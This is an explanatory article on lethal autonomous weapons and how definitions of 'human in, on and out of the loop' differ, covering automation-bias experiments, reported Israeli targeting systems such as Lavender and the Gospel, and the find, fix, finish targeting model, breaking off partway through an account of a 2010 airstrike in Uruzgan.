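# Lethal autonomous weapons with humans out of the loop, and the find, fix, finish model of targeting

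## What an autonomous weapon is

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. A person launches it or switches it on, and its sensors and software then determine which object or person it strikes and when. Campaigners call such weapons "killer robots", and diplomats call them lethal autonomous weapons systems. The phrase "human out of the loop" is narrower and describes a weapon that attacks when nobody approves the attack or can realistically stop it. A gun that fires by itself while a sailor watches, ready to switch it off, is also autonomous, but the sailor is not out of the loop.

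Autonomous weapons have existed for decades. The US Navy's Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that shoots down missiles approaching a ship, entered service in 1980. The international lawyer Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that it searches, tracks and fires without input from its operator. Governments have still struggled to define these weapons. They had discussed them for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN treaty whose members decide by consensus, before 128 countries agreed in September 2026 on a text describing them, according to The Express Tribune's *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026).

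### Two definitions and where they part

Most writers start from one of two definitions. The American one comes from Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which dates from 2012. The current version, the U.S. Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")* (2023), defines an autonomous weapon as one that, after activation, "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". To engage a target is to attack it. The 2012 text had "a human operator", and Human Rights Watch (2023) noted that the word "human" had been removed. The change makes little difference, because the glossary defines an operator as a person.

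The other definition comes from the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the Geneva organisation that promotes the law of war. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) defines these as weapons that "select and engage one or more targets without further human intervention". The ICRC adds that something in the surroundings triggers the strike, when sensor readings match a stored description.

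Read on their own, the two definitions cover nearly the same weapons, but the ICRC and the Pentagon apply them differently. Landmines are the clearest example. A mine lies armed until a person or vehicle sets it off, and nobody approves the explosion. The ICRC therefore counts mines as autonomous weapons, though unsophisticated ones. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, so American policy does not have to settle whether they are autonomous weapons.

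A munition fired at a column of tanks is harder to classify. The Pentagon has a separate category, the semi-autonomous weapon, which is intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as such a group, but a model of tank does not. Sensor-fused munitions scan the ground below them and fire when they detect a vehicle. The ICRC lists them as autonomous weapons. Under the American definition, one would arguably be semi-autonomous whenever an operator sent it against a single formation, even though no person chose which tank it hit.

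The Pentagon's directive does not specify how long a formation remains the group that the operator selected. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, an article in the online law and security journal Just Security, describes a drone swarm launched at tanks that a reconnaissance aircraft spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks, they are doing something close to what the directive calls autonomous, based on a human choice that no longer fits the situation. In 2026 the White House ordered the Pentagon to review and update the directive.

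The word "can" is also ambiguous. Anduril, an American defence company, makes a drone called the Altius that can recognise and track targets by itself, but its chief executive said in 2023 that an operator makes the final call on each attack. The Altius is therefore arguably autonomous in capability but semi-autonomous in use. In the CCW talks, the chair of the expert group favoured capability, telling delegates that the agreed description does not depend on the purpose a system was designed for, according to a United Nations transcript from September 2026. Taken literally, that would include many weapons whose human approval step depends on settings and orders.

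### What falls outside the definition

Target selection is the defining feature of an autonomous weapon. Sari calls it the "definitional core" in the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), and it separates autonomous weapons from several things people confuse with them.

A remotely piloted drone has no one on board, but a pilot somewhere else controls it, looks through its camera, picks the target and fires.

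A guided missile may steer itself for the last part of its flight with no link to the people who fired it. If a person picked the target beforehand, this is terminal guidance, and neither the U.S. Department of Defense nor the ICRC counts the missile as an autonomous weapon. Some missiles find their target only after launch. The Department still treats these as semi-autonomous, provided that crews follow tactics that make it as likely as possible that the seeker will find only the targets they selected. The classification therefore depends partly on the crew's tactics, which an inspector could not determine by examining the missile.

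A decision-support system is software that proposes targets or courses of action to people. It applies no force itself, so Sari argues that the legal rules on weapons apply to autonomous weapons but not to this software. The software still matters because, according to Just Security, AI in the war in Iran already automates or advises on steps before and after a weapon is fired.

Autonomy in flight or navigation does not determine whether a system is an autonomous weapon. A drone may take off, follow a route, avoid a hillside and fly home with no one at the controls, but it is not an autonomous weapon if it waits for a person to choose what it attacks. The ICRC's definition does include mines, even though they cannot move.

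### Neither AI nor a robot body

An autonomous weapon does not need artificial intelligence, and some, such as certain mines, are purely mechanical. The ICRC describes the technology as anything from rudimentary to complex and says it "may, but need not" involve AI. The weapon can be a gun on a ship's deck, a missile or a box in the ground. AI changes what such weapons can do, mainly by letting them recognise more kinds of target in more cluttered places, and it can make their behaviour harder to predict.

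Some governments and scholars prefer a stricter test. Britain's Ministry of Defence once reserved the word "autonomous" for systems "capable of understanding higher-level intent and direction", which let it state that it had no fully autonomous weapons and no intention of developing any. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, object that such a definition serves a political aim and departs from what almost everyone else means by the term. They also criticize a scholarly definition based on machines that change their own internal states and perhaps their own rules of operation. They argue that no state could test such a weapon well enough to use it lawfully, so anyone who accepts the definition has already decided that the weapons must be banned.

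They do not think the broad definition is good either. It groups landmines with missile interceptors and radar-hunting missiles and, read literally, includes military dogs and even human soldiers, who also select and engage targets. They propose keeping the broad wording as a base, restricting it to machines, and adding terms to suit the discussion, such as a limit to weapons aimed at people. That seems right. The broad definition is a poor guide to which weapons are dangerous, but it was never meant to be one, and a narrower definition tends to assume an answer to that question.

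### Target profiles

People usually give an autonomous weapon a target profile rather than a picture of one specific target. The profile is a description, in terms a sensor can measure, that an object or person must match for the weapon to attack. It can be based on heat, light, shape, speed, weight, sound or radio signals. For a simple anti-vehicle mine, the profile may be little more than enough weight on the fuse.

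The Harpy, an Israeli weapon from the early 1990s, is a loitering munition, a flying weapon that waits or searches over an area before it dives on a target. It attacks air-defence radars. Sari's article for the Lieber Institute describes how it works. Operators launch the Harpy into a chosen area without needing to know where any radar is. It circles and compares each radar signal it detects with a stored library of signals from hostile air-defence systems. If a signal matches, the Harpy dives on the radar, but it breaks off the attack if the radar stops transmitting.

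Humans decided in advance that active enemy radars are lawful targets, assembled the library and set how confident a match must be. They left the machine to determine whether a particular object belongs to the target category, a step Sari calls individuation. Agreeing that mobile rocket launchers are legitimate targets does not establish that the object in front of the sensor is a launcher rather than, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

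This division of labour explains a long dispute over the verb "identify". In 2025 several delegations to the CCW wanted its text to describe weapons that identify targets as well as select and engage them. Laura Varella, who reported on the session for the disarmament group Reaching Critical Will in *Make It or Break It* (2025), found that they meant different things by the word. Some meant recognising an object that fits the target profile, while others meant drawing up the profile. The ICRC warned that the second reading would exclude many autonomous weapons, since they cannot set their own profiles. The treaty's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) put the verb back that December, but its draft, the CCW GGE on LAWS's *Rolling Text* (2025), specifies that a weapon is still covered if a human operator sets the parameters of the target.

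A target profile is, in the words of the ICRC's *Autonomous weapons*, a "generalized approximation of a type of target", so the person who activates the weapon may not know what it will strike, or when, or where. Whoever launches a Harpy chooses a kind of target and an area, but which radar it destroys depends on which enemy crew is transmitting as it passes. This uncertainty varies a lot between weapons. A soldier who lays a mine knows exactly where it will explode, but not under whom or in which year. A ship's crew that switches on a defensive gun can be fairly sure that it will fire soon, at something close by that is flying fast towards the ship.

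Armed forces currently use autonomous weapons mostly against missiles, radars and warships, in places without civilians and with a supervisor who can intervene, according to the ICRC's *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), an earlier edition of its paper. In the ICRC's view, these limits are loosening as armies adopt loitering munitions and swarms and widen the range of targets. The ICRC also objects to saying that weapons make a "decision", because a human always decides to launch them.

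### What "lethal" adds

The word "lethal" is in the official name of the CCW talks, and it has been disputed about as much as "identify". China, India, Israel, Russia, Ukraine and the United States are among the states that want to keep it because it is in the group's mandate. Brazil, Mexico, Norway, Switzerland and many others see no need for it. According to Varella, they argue that the law of war does not classify weapons by whether they kill, that death is an effect of using a weapon rather than a feature of the weapon, and that autonomous weapons can also injure people or damage property. The Pentagon's directive covers both lethal and non-lethal force.

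The September 2026 text keeps the word "lethal" and describes weapons capable of engaging a target "in a way that results in loss of life". Lundgren and Wood doubt that this narrows the definition. Even a system built only to shoot down missiles can kill people if the debris falls on a town. If they are right, a reader can infer from "lethal" which negotiation a document comes from, but not much about the weapon.

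### Three rules of the law of war

Autonomous weapons are already subject to the law of war, also called international humanitarian law, which limits how the parties to an armed conflict may fight. Three of its rules come up in almost every argument about these weapons.

The principle of distinction requires attackers to tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects. Attackers may target only combatants and military objects.

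The proportionality rule forbids an attack if the attacker should expect it to cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule allows some civilian harm, so someone has to judge how much is excessive.

Precautions are the steps that those who plan or decide on an attack must take to spare civilians. They must do everything feasible to verify that the target is military, and they must choose weapons and methods that limit the harm to civilians.

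### Why armed forces want them

Armed forces want autonomous weapons because they can react faster than people and work without a radio link. A crew facing a salvo of incoming missiles may not have time to approve each shot, and a drone that needs no pilot can keep working when the enemy jams its signal. One operator can also send out many such weapons at once, and fewer soldiers have to go into combat.

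## What in, on and out of the loop mean

The phrase "human in the loop" comes from engineering, where a loop is a control system's cycle of measuring, acting, and measuring again. In *The End of the Loop*, DiNapoli (2026) finds the phrase in a 1965 review for NASA that divided control systems into those with a human in the loop and those without. For weapons, the loop usually means the steps from selecting a target to attacking it.

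*Losing Humanity*, a 2012 report by the campaign group Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, contains the best-known scheme for classifying robotic weapons by what the person does. With a human in the loop, the weapon selects targets and uses force only on a human command, as armed drones did at the time. With a human on the loop, it selects and attacks targets by itself while an operator supervises it and can override it. With the human out of the loop, it selects and attacks targets without any human input or interaction.

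The practical difference between "in" and "on" the loop appears when the operator does nothing. If the operator hesitates, looks away or loses the radio link, an in-the-loop weapon does not fire, but an on-the-loop weapon does.

Human Rights Watch also counts a weapon as "fully autonomous" if a human is on the loop but supervises it so little that the weapon is "effectively out-of-the-loop". Two identical guns could therefore belong in different categories if one crew watches a single screen and the other watches twelve. The group did not specify how much supervision is enough to avoid this label. In its *Review of the 2012 US Policy on Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2013), it asked whether one operator managing a dozen on-the-loop weapons would be exercising an appropriate level of judgement, but did not answer.

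The same review matches the three terms to the Pentagon's, but the fit is loose.

| Loop term | If the person does nothing | Nearest Pentagon term | Where the two differ |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No attack | Semi-autonomous | The Pentagon's term includes weapons sent against a group, when no person picks the individual target |
| On the loop | The weapon attacks | Human-supervised autonomous (now "operator-supervised") | Human Rights Watch counts barely supervised weapons as out of the loop |
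| Out of the loop | The weapon attacks | Autonomous | The Pentagon's term includes supervised weapons too |

Other writers use the words differently. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, equates "on the loop" with "semi-autonomous". One of its examples is a self-aiming rifle that decides when to shoot at a target a person has selected. Human Rights Watch would probably place that rifle in the loop. According to DiNapoli, Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, has described a person as out of the loop if they only give the initial order.

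Classifications of the same weapon can differ widely, as they do for the Phalanx, a ship-defence gun. Human Rights Watch called it "automatic" because it runs a fixed sequence in a structured setting, and did not want to ban it. The entry in *Warfare* puts it out of the loop. Its crew can switch it off, but they are far less able than the machine to monitor and react, by a margin that depends on the speed and distance of the incoming threat.

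### When a veto is real

A supervisor can stop a weapon only if there is time to do so. The time before an incoming object arrives is its distance divided by its speed. What remains for the supervisor is that figure less the time a person needs to notice the object, judge what it is and act:

spare time = (distance ÷ speed) − human response time

As an illustration, suppose a missile flies at 300 metres a second, a little below the speed of sound, and the supervisor needs 10 seconds in all to veto an engagement. If the radar detects the missile at 6 kilometres, it arrives 20 seconds later, which leaves the supervisor 10 seconds to spare. If the radar detects it at 2 kilometres, it arrives in under 7 seconds, more than 3 seconds before the supervisor can finish. At 3 kilometres, the supervisor has exactly the 10 seconds needed.

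A drone flying at 50 metres a second takes 40 seconds to cover the same 2 kilometres, which leaves the supervisor 30 seconds. The supervisor is therefore on the loop against the drone but out of the loop against the missile, even though the gun, crew and off switch are the same.

This calculation overstates the supervisor's ability to intervene. The gun has to fire before the missile arrives, so the supervisor has less time to stop the shot than the time to impact. The calculation also assumes a single target. If four missiles appear together at 6 kilometres, the supervisor needs 40 seconds to judge them one after another but has only 20. Switching off the whole gun is quicker, but it leaves the ship undefended.

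A loitering munition that circles for an hour far from its operator gives a supervisor plenty of time to intervene by this formula. But the supervisor has no veto if the enemy jams the radio link or the weapon never had one.

According to Human Rights Watch, the Pentagon's 2012 directive allowed human-supervised weapons, unless senior officials granted a waiver, only for local defence against "time-critical or saturation attacks", and never to select people as targets. This is awkward because those attacks leave a supervisor the least time to intervene. The safety of an airliner near such a ship therefore depends mostly on what the crew and designers decided beforehand about when to switch the gun on, which part of the sky it covers and what its target profile includes.

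### Why supervisors miss what they have time to catch

Even a supervisor with enough time may not use it well. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an "irony of automation": the more an automatic system can do, the more its operator's skills and awareness fade, so the operator is least prepared when needed. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, apply the idea to AI agents, programs that carry out tasks in many steps. They describe approval fatigue, in which users who are repeatedly asked for permission stop paying attention to what they approve. They write about software in general, but a weapons operator who has seen a thousand correct alerts is in a similar position.

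Psychologists call the general effect the out-of-the-loop performance problem. A person who only monitors receives information passively, loses situation awareness (the grasp of what is happening and what it means), and is slow to take over when the automation fails. In this literature, someone can be "out of the loop" while sitting at the controls, which supports Human Rights Watch's point about nominal supervisors. One remedy is to leave people part of the task. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) examined ways to share the work between person and machine, at levels between full manual and full automatic control, to keep operators involved.

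Automation bias, a related failing, is the tendency to rely too much on a machine's recommendations. It produces errors of commission, when people follow bad advice, and errors of omission, when they fail to act because the machine did not alert them.

Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, measured errors of commission in a simulated drone war. Participants saw eight images for about two-thirds of a second each, all marked with a symbol for enemy or civilian. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to say whether it had been marked as enemy or civilian. A robot agreed or disagreed with their answer, and they answered again before choosing whether to fire a missile. The robot had told participants that it could be wrong, but they did not know that it agreed or disagreed at random.

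In the first experiment, with 135 people, participants reversed their identification in 58.3% of the cases where the robot disagreed, and their accuracy fell from 72.1% initially to 53.8% after the disagreement. In the second, with 423 people online, they reversed it in 67.3% of such cases, and accuracy fell from 65.0% to 41.3%, which is worse than guessing. When people are usually right, a robot that disagrees with them at random will usually be wrong, so deferring to it lowers their accuracy.

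These results do not transfer directly to a military control room. The participants had no relevant training, the task did not resemble real targeting, and nobody told them how they were doing. They could check the robot's opinion only against a fading memory. Those who changed their answer had been about 49% confident in it, compared with about 66% for those who kept theirs.

People seem to do better when they can check for themselves. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, asked 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, to tell friendly aircraft from hostile ones by the shape of the wings and tail. They compared the cadets with 702 civilians of similar age and education who had done the same task in 2022. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to identify an aircraft, received advice supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could then change their answer.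 In the easier rounds, where all the information needed was visible, cadets followed wrong AI advice in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%.

Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. For trials with wrong advice, Kahn and colleagues estimate that 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of civilians' answers followed it, after adjusting for differences such as practice scores. Both rates are still far below those in the drone simulation, although the two studies measured slightly different things. The cadets' training may explain why they followed wrong advice less often, but they also knew more about AI and took the test three years after the civilians, when AI tools were much more common.

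Knowing a little about AI may not protect people from automation bias. Horowitz and Kahn's *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2023), a survey experiment with 9,000 adults in nine countries, found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Automation bias appeared among those who knew a little, then levelled off among those who knew most. A 2016 review that Kahn and colleagues cite found that people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate systems than with ones whose accuracy varied.

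People also reject good advice. In the West Point study, both cadets and civilians kept their own answer despite correct AI advice in about 45% of trials, though this measure doesn't distinguish distrust of the AI from ordinary confidence in their own answer. Kahn and colleagues say the crew of the USS Vincennes, who shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, had rejected their combat system's correct identification of the plane.

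Both experiments tested people in the loop, who received advice and then decided. Neither tested a supervisor who must notice, unprompted, that a weapon is about to attack the wrong target. Kahn and colleagues say their design could not measure errors of omission, and those are the errors that matter most when a weapon fires unless someone stops it.

### Quick approval: Lavender, the Gospel and Maven

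In the reverse case, a person approves every attack but may barely consider each one. Decision-support systems create this risk because they can propose targets faster than people can examine them.

The most disputed example comes from Gaza. In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described an Israeli military system called Lavender, based on interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers. They had reported earlier on another system, the Gospel. According to Common Dreams, an American news site, the Gospel proposes buildings and structures as targets, while Lavender marks people.

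According to +972 Magazine's *Lavender*, the system marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants in the first weeks of the war. The army gave officers sweeping approval to adopt its lists, without requiring them to check why the machine had chosen someone or to examine the underlying intelligence. One source called the human role a "rubber stamp" and reported normally spending about 20 seconds on each target, to make sure the person was male.

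The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejected this account. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2024), the IDF denied using any AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or tries to predict whether someone is one, and described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. According to The Conversation, the IDF also said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definitions. The same article quoted an Israeli intelligence officer as saying that human review of every AI-generated target was "not feasible at all".

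The two accounts overlap more than their language suggests. Opinio Juris' *Expedient or Reckless?* (2024) points out that a tool that only gathers data can still start the targeting process, and that the legal and ethical issue is what analysts do after the machine's initial output. Outsiders cannot settle what analysts do at that stage. Fortune could not verify the unnamed officers' claims, and *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza*, from the British defence institute RUSI, concluded that nobody could fully check them without access to the IDF's systems. RUSI nevertheless judged that the tools had been used more for speed than for accuracy. Kahn and colleagues think that early reports of operators having only seconds to decide were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence Israeli commanders had chosen to accept.

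At 20 seconds a name, one analyst could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours, or 26 eight-hour days. At half an hour a name, the list would take 18,500 hours, or more than nine years of full-time work. These are not estimates of what the army did, since it may not have acted on every name. But a force that wants to use such a list quickly must either assign many analysts or shorten the review.

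If the officers' account is roughly right, the loop scheme ranks these cases oddly. A strike that an analyst approves after 20 seconds has a human in the loop, the category with the most human control. A ship's gun firing at missiles has a human on the loop at best, though its crew may have thought much harder about what it could hit.

The American counterpart is the Maven Smart System, which grew out of a Pentagon AI programme called Project Maven. It combines data from many sources and uses computer vision to help find targets. Kahn and colleagues report that, before 2026, the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it with 20 people to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. In the war against Iran, US Central Command reportedly used it to give commanders information in minutes that had once taken hours or days. *Defining Autonomy*,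 from the Washington research institute CSIS, reports that in March 2026 the Pentagon made it a formal programme with its own place in the budget process.

The staffing figures imply that each person handles about a hundred times as much targeting work as before. Much of the work the software replaced was probably searching and copying, which people did more slowly and no better. The figures do not show how long anyone spends judging a proposed target, which one would need to know to compare Maven with the allegations about Lavender.

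### Whether the loop is a useful idea

Several military writers want to drop the idea of the loop altogether. In *A Human-Centric Framework*, a US Army War College monograph, Deveraux (2026) argues that a human is always in the loop, because people design the weapon, give it a mission and decide when and where to use it. He thinks the usual debate focuses on the last moments of a strike and neglects the orders that led to it. He quotes Air Force officer Joseph Chapa, the service's first chief responsible AI ethics officer, who says that whether there is a human in the loop "depends upon where we draw the loop".

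DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, illustrates the point with adaptive cruise control, which adjusts a car's speed to the traffic. The driver is in the loop if the loop means driving the car, but on it if the loop means only keeping a safe distance, which the driver watches the system do. The same difficulty arises with the "loyal wingman", an uncrewed aircraft that the US Air Force is developing to fly with its fighters. A pilot might give it a mission and leave it to work out the details. Whether the pilot is then in or on the loop depends on whether the loop means the mission or the individual shot.

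Chapa is right that the phrase is ambiguous on its own, but this is easy to fix by saying what the loop covers. Human Rights Watch defined the loop as selecting a target and attacking it, and anyone using the term can do the same. Deveraux's wider loop has the advantage of directing attention to planning, when commanders can still change what a weapon will be able to hit. But a loop that wide no longer separates weapons that have a human in the loop from weapons that don't. People design and place minefields, so by this standard a mine has a human in the loop even if it explodes under someone ten years later.

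DiNapoli's more damaging objection is that the loop sets no minimum quality for human involvement. A person who studies a target for an hour and one who clicks "approve" without looking are both in the loop. Experiments on automation bias and reporting from Gaza suggest that this is a serious gap. He would replace the loop with meaningful human control, a standard that the military could meet by various means during development and use. This standard rightly focuses on the quality of human involvement, but there is no agreed definition of "meaningful".

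Just Security instead presents autonomy as a spectrum, based on how much control an operator has over identifying, tracking and engaging a target. This suits weapons such as the Altius drone, which operators can give more or less freedom, and it also covers crews who have less control when targets approach faster. A spectrum works less well as a rule, because a law that forbids something needs a clear threshold, which a spectrum does not provide.

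In *Meaningful Human Command*, Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) argue that even meaningful human control demands too much supervision. They start from mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of an operation and trusts subordinates to work out how to achieve it. They argue that a machine could receive orders in the same way. This approach fits how Western armed forces say they already operate, and it does not depend on a person reacting faster than a missile. It also places responsibility on the whole military unit and its procedures.

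Their own fictional example shows the weakness. A commander sends a driverless vehicle to evacuate a wounded soldier and tells it to report back if a change of route would add more than 5% to the journey. A fallen tree forces a 7% detour. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message fails in a radio dead zone and the vehicle goes ahead. That is sensible for an ambulance, but a weapon that did the same would exceed its commander's limit without the commander knowing. Human subordinates also share training, a culture and a fear of punishment with their commander. Hepworth and colleagues accept that mutual trust does not work in the same way with machines, and that building reliable limits from a commander's intent is an unsolved problem.

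The last proposal changes what counts as the weapon. CSIS argues that the decision to kill is moving from the drone to the software that commands many drones at once. It would extend the Pentagon's definition to any agent that meets its criteria, whether the agent is inside a munition or is software that directs a force. For example, a program might choose targets for a hundred simple drones without a person's involvement, and each drone would attack only the target it receives. The wider definition would cover that program, whereas examining each drone separately would find nothing that selects targets.

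CSIS is less clear about where its definition stops. It says the Pentagon's policy would then cover any agent in the military whose actions can lead to a kill, which might include a program that only ranks intelligence reports. But the definition requires the software to both select and engage targets, which would exclude Lavender, the Gospel and Maven as their users describe them. An army could keep almost any targeting software outside the definition by having someone approve each strike, however briefly.

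## The find, fix, finish model and where it came from

Find, fix, finish divides an attack into three steps, whereas "the loop" refers to a person's role in it. Soldiers detect a possible target, establish what and where it is, and then act against it. Armed forces use the sequence mainly to organise people, including analysts, surveillance crews, commanders and the troops who carry out a raid.

### What goes into each step

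US special operations forces use a longer form called F3EAD (pronounced "feed"), which stands for find, fix, finish, exploit, analyze, disseminate. The work begins before the find step, when a commander decides which targets matter. The U.S. Army's field manual *Army Targeting* (2023) lists what the staff must settle at this point, including whether the threat is real, how important a potential target is and what effects an attack would have.

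Finding a target means getting a starting point for collecting intelligence, according to Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (2012), an article by two US Army majors who had served in special operations units. The starting point may be a known person, a building or an organisation, and a unit can nominate it or receive it from a higher headquarters. The Army manual allows days or weeks for this step because analysts also map the network around the target. The step produces leads, but Gabriel Fanelli, a former Special Forces sergeant, writes in Grey Dynamics' *F3EAD* that analysts should expect false positives and that one danger is settling too early on a single hypothesis.

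Fixing a target means confirming who it is and establishing a place and time at which troops could act. Drawing on the experience of special operations task forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, Flynn, Juergens and Cantrell (2008) explain in *Employing ISR* that one kind of intelligence is rarely enough. An intercepted signal can locate someone without revealing who it is, and aircraft video can follow a man without identifying him. An informant may know what he intends but not exactly where he is.

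The finish is whatever action the commander orders. It can be a missile strike or an assault, but the Small Wars Journal article also counts prosecuting someone or disrupting a network of couriers. "Finish" refers more to finishing a mission than to finishing enemy forces. Flynn and colleagues write that the task forces normally preferred to capture people, because prisoners could answer questions. When a task force had someone under surveillance, it could raid, call an airstrike, bring in another sensor or keep watching.

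Special forces regard the steps after "finish" as the main effort. Troops search the site for phones and papers, and interrogators question prisoners (exploit). Analysts work out what the material means (analyze) and send the results to other units, agencies and allies (disseminate). The results supply leads for the next hunt, so the sequence repeats. A unit may look for one person, prepare to raid a second and read the papers of a third on the same day.

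### From Latin America to Iraq

The Small Wars Journal article calls find, fix, finish a "legacy" model that concentrated on lethal attacks. Special forces later added the other verbs because they thought those tasks needed more emphasis.

Accounts conflict on where the longer form came from. Gomez (2011), in *The Targeting Process*, dates it to the 1980s, when US special forces advised Latin American armies fighting communist movements. The Americans helped with the analysis and might guard the outer perimeter, but local troops carried out the finish. *F3EA*, an article in the Australian Army Journal, says the method emerged from the wars in Afghanistan and Iraq. Gomez's evidence for the 1980s is thin, because the only source he cites for the earlier origin is *Killing Pablo*, Mark Bowden's book on the hunt for the drug trafficker Pablo Escobar, which ended in 1993. Both accounts could be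 partly right if soldiers used the pattern in Latin America and later formalized it in Iraq.

In Gomez's version, one country's forces helped to find the target and another's attacked it. Early in the war on terror, an intelligence organisation might find and fix a target, a special forces unit would finish it, and other units would interrogate the prisoners. Flynn and colleagues call the delay at each handover an "organizational blink". In Iraq, the task force they describe instead put everyone in one operations centre under one commander, who did not need to seek higher permission. The task force could then act on a target within minutes of observing it.

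The best-known result was the June 2006 airstrike that killed Abu Musab al-Zarqawi, the leader of al-Qaeda in Iraq, after more than 600 hours of surveillance and reconnaissance of his network. Flynn and colleagues mention hundreds of successful operations but don't say how many failed. Flynn was director of intelligence at US Central Command when the article appeared, so the article is an insider's case for the method.

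Other soldiers were more critical. Gomez complains that the sequence neglects the "decide" step and can lead to "targeting for the sake of targeting". He quotes General Stanley McChrystal, who commanded the coalition in Afghanistan, as saying that killing two of ten Taliban leaves more like 20 enemies than eight, because the dead men had friends and relatives. Grey Dynamics reports another criticism, that checks can erode when the same cell finds, fixes and finishes a target. The handovers that slowed the hunt in Iraq had also meant that people who had not collected the evidence saw it.

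The Army manual still recommends the method, mainly for hunting individuals, though the wars that made it famous have ended. Small Wars Journal's *F3EAD* (2025), a short staff note, argues that the method's logic also applies to large-scale war, but asks whether armies can expand it without losing the precision and restraint that made it work.

### The air force version

The US Air Force uses a different sequence (find, fix, track, target, engage, assess) for targets that appear too late for the day's planned missions, such as a mobile missile launcher. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) traces it to an October 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then the Air Force's chief of staff. Fogleman predicted that by about 2025 armed forces would be able to find, fix or track, and target any moving object on the Earth's surface. Others later added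 "engage" and "assess".

The table follows the service's current doctrine, the U.S. Air Force's *Targeting*, which gives "kill chain" as the informal name for the sequence.

| Air force step | What people do | What comes out | Nearest special forces step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find | Watch areas that commanders have given priority | A possible target | Find |
| Fix | Confirm its identity and position | A target located well enough to attack | Fix |
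| Track | Keep it under observation | A continuous track; if they lose it, they return to "fix" or even "find" | Fix |
| Target | Check the law and the no-strike list, estimate civilian harm, choose a weapon, get approval | An approved attack | None |
| Engage | Confirm that the target is hostile, order the attack and carry it out | The attack | Finish |
| Assess | Collect information on the result | A judgement on whether to attack again | Exploit and analyze |

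The most important difference is the "target" step, which makes approval a separate step. The U.S. Air Force says it can take longer than any other step because staff have so much to check. Special forces commanders also approve attacks, somewhere between "fix" and "finish", but their model has no separate step for it. Allies adapt the list to their own needs. NATO (2016) includes a reservation by Italy that adds "exploit" and places positive identification of an unplanned target in the "fix" step.

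Air force commanders have long wanted to complete the chain faster. During the Kosovo war of 1999, redirecting a spy plane, analysing its pictures in California and passing a target to aircraft over the battlefield sometimes took as little as 12 minutes. General John Jumper, then head of Air Combat Command, told a symposium that the goal was "single-digit minutes". He also complained about late vetoes, which forced commanders to recall or break up formations already on their way. If the first aircraft were called off a target, the crews behind them could face a threat they had expected to be gone. Cancelling an attack can therefore be dangerous, and more so the later the order comes.

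### Why armed forces work on every link

A chain of steps fails if any one of them fails. Suppose, with invented figures, that a force finds 90% of the targets it looks for, correctly fixes 80% of those it finds and successfully attacks 70% of those it has fixed. Its chance of completing all three steps is:

0.9 × 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.504

That is about half, although each step succeeds at least 70% of the time. A longer chain needs more reliable steps to reach the same overall success rate. If six steps each succeed 90% of the time, all six succeed only about 53% of the time.

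A perfect weapon would raise the three-step figure only to 72%, because finding and fixing would still sometimes fail. Adding ten percentage points to the weakest step raises the total to about 58%, compared with 56% for the strongest step. A force with good missiles therefore gains more from better sensors and faster analysis than from better missiles. This fits Jumper's priorities in 2000, when he called engagement the Air Force's "strong suit" and said that it was working hardest on "find", according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

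The calculation treats a wrong identification as the end of the attempt, but it can also lead to an attack. Out of 100 targets, the imaginary force finds 90 and misidentifies 18 of them. If somebody notices the mistakes, the force leaves those 18 alone. If nobody notices, and 70% of attacks still succeed, the force hits about 50 correct targets and 13 wrong ones, so about one successful attack in five hits the wrong person or object. Making the finish more reliable would increase the number of both correct and wrong targets hit.

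Misidentification led to about half of the civilian casualties that American forces caused in Afghanistan, according to CNA (2018), a research organisation that works for the US Navy.

### A strike in Uruzgan

One of CNA's cases shows how a mistaken fix can go uncorrected despite several hours of human attention. CNA does not sort the events into find, fix and finish, but they fit the model. Early on 21 February 2010, a US Special Forces team flew into western Uruzgan province in Afghanistan with Afghan soldiers and police. They planned to seal off and search an area in daylight, with a Predator drone and a gunship in support. People had at least five chances to doubt, delay or stop what followed.

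1. Find: while the team waited for dawn, it received intelligence that enemy forces were going to attack. The Predator then observed two SUVs driving towards the team, and the Americans assumed that they carried the attackers. Someone could have asked what else connected the vehicles with the warning.
2. Fix: the Predator followed the vehicles for about three and a half hours. They changed direction several times, stopped so that the occupants could pray, and moved away until they were about 12 kilometres from the team. A pickup truck joined them. There was time to wait, and growing reason to doubt that the convoy was an immediate threat.
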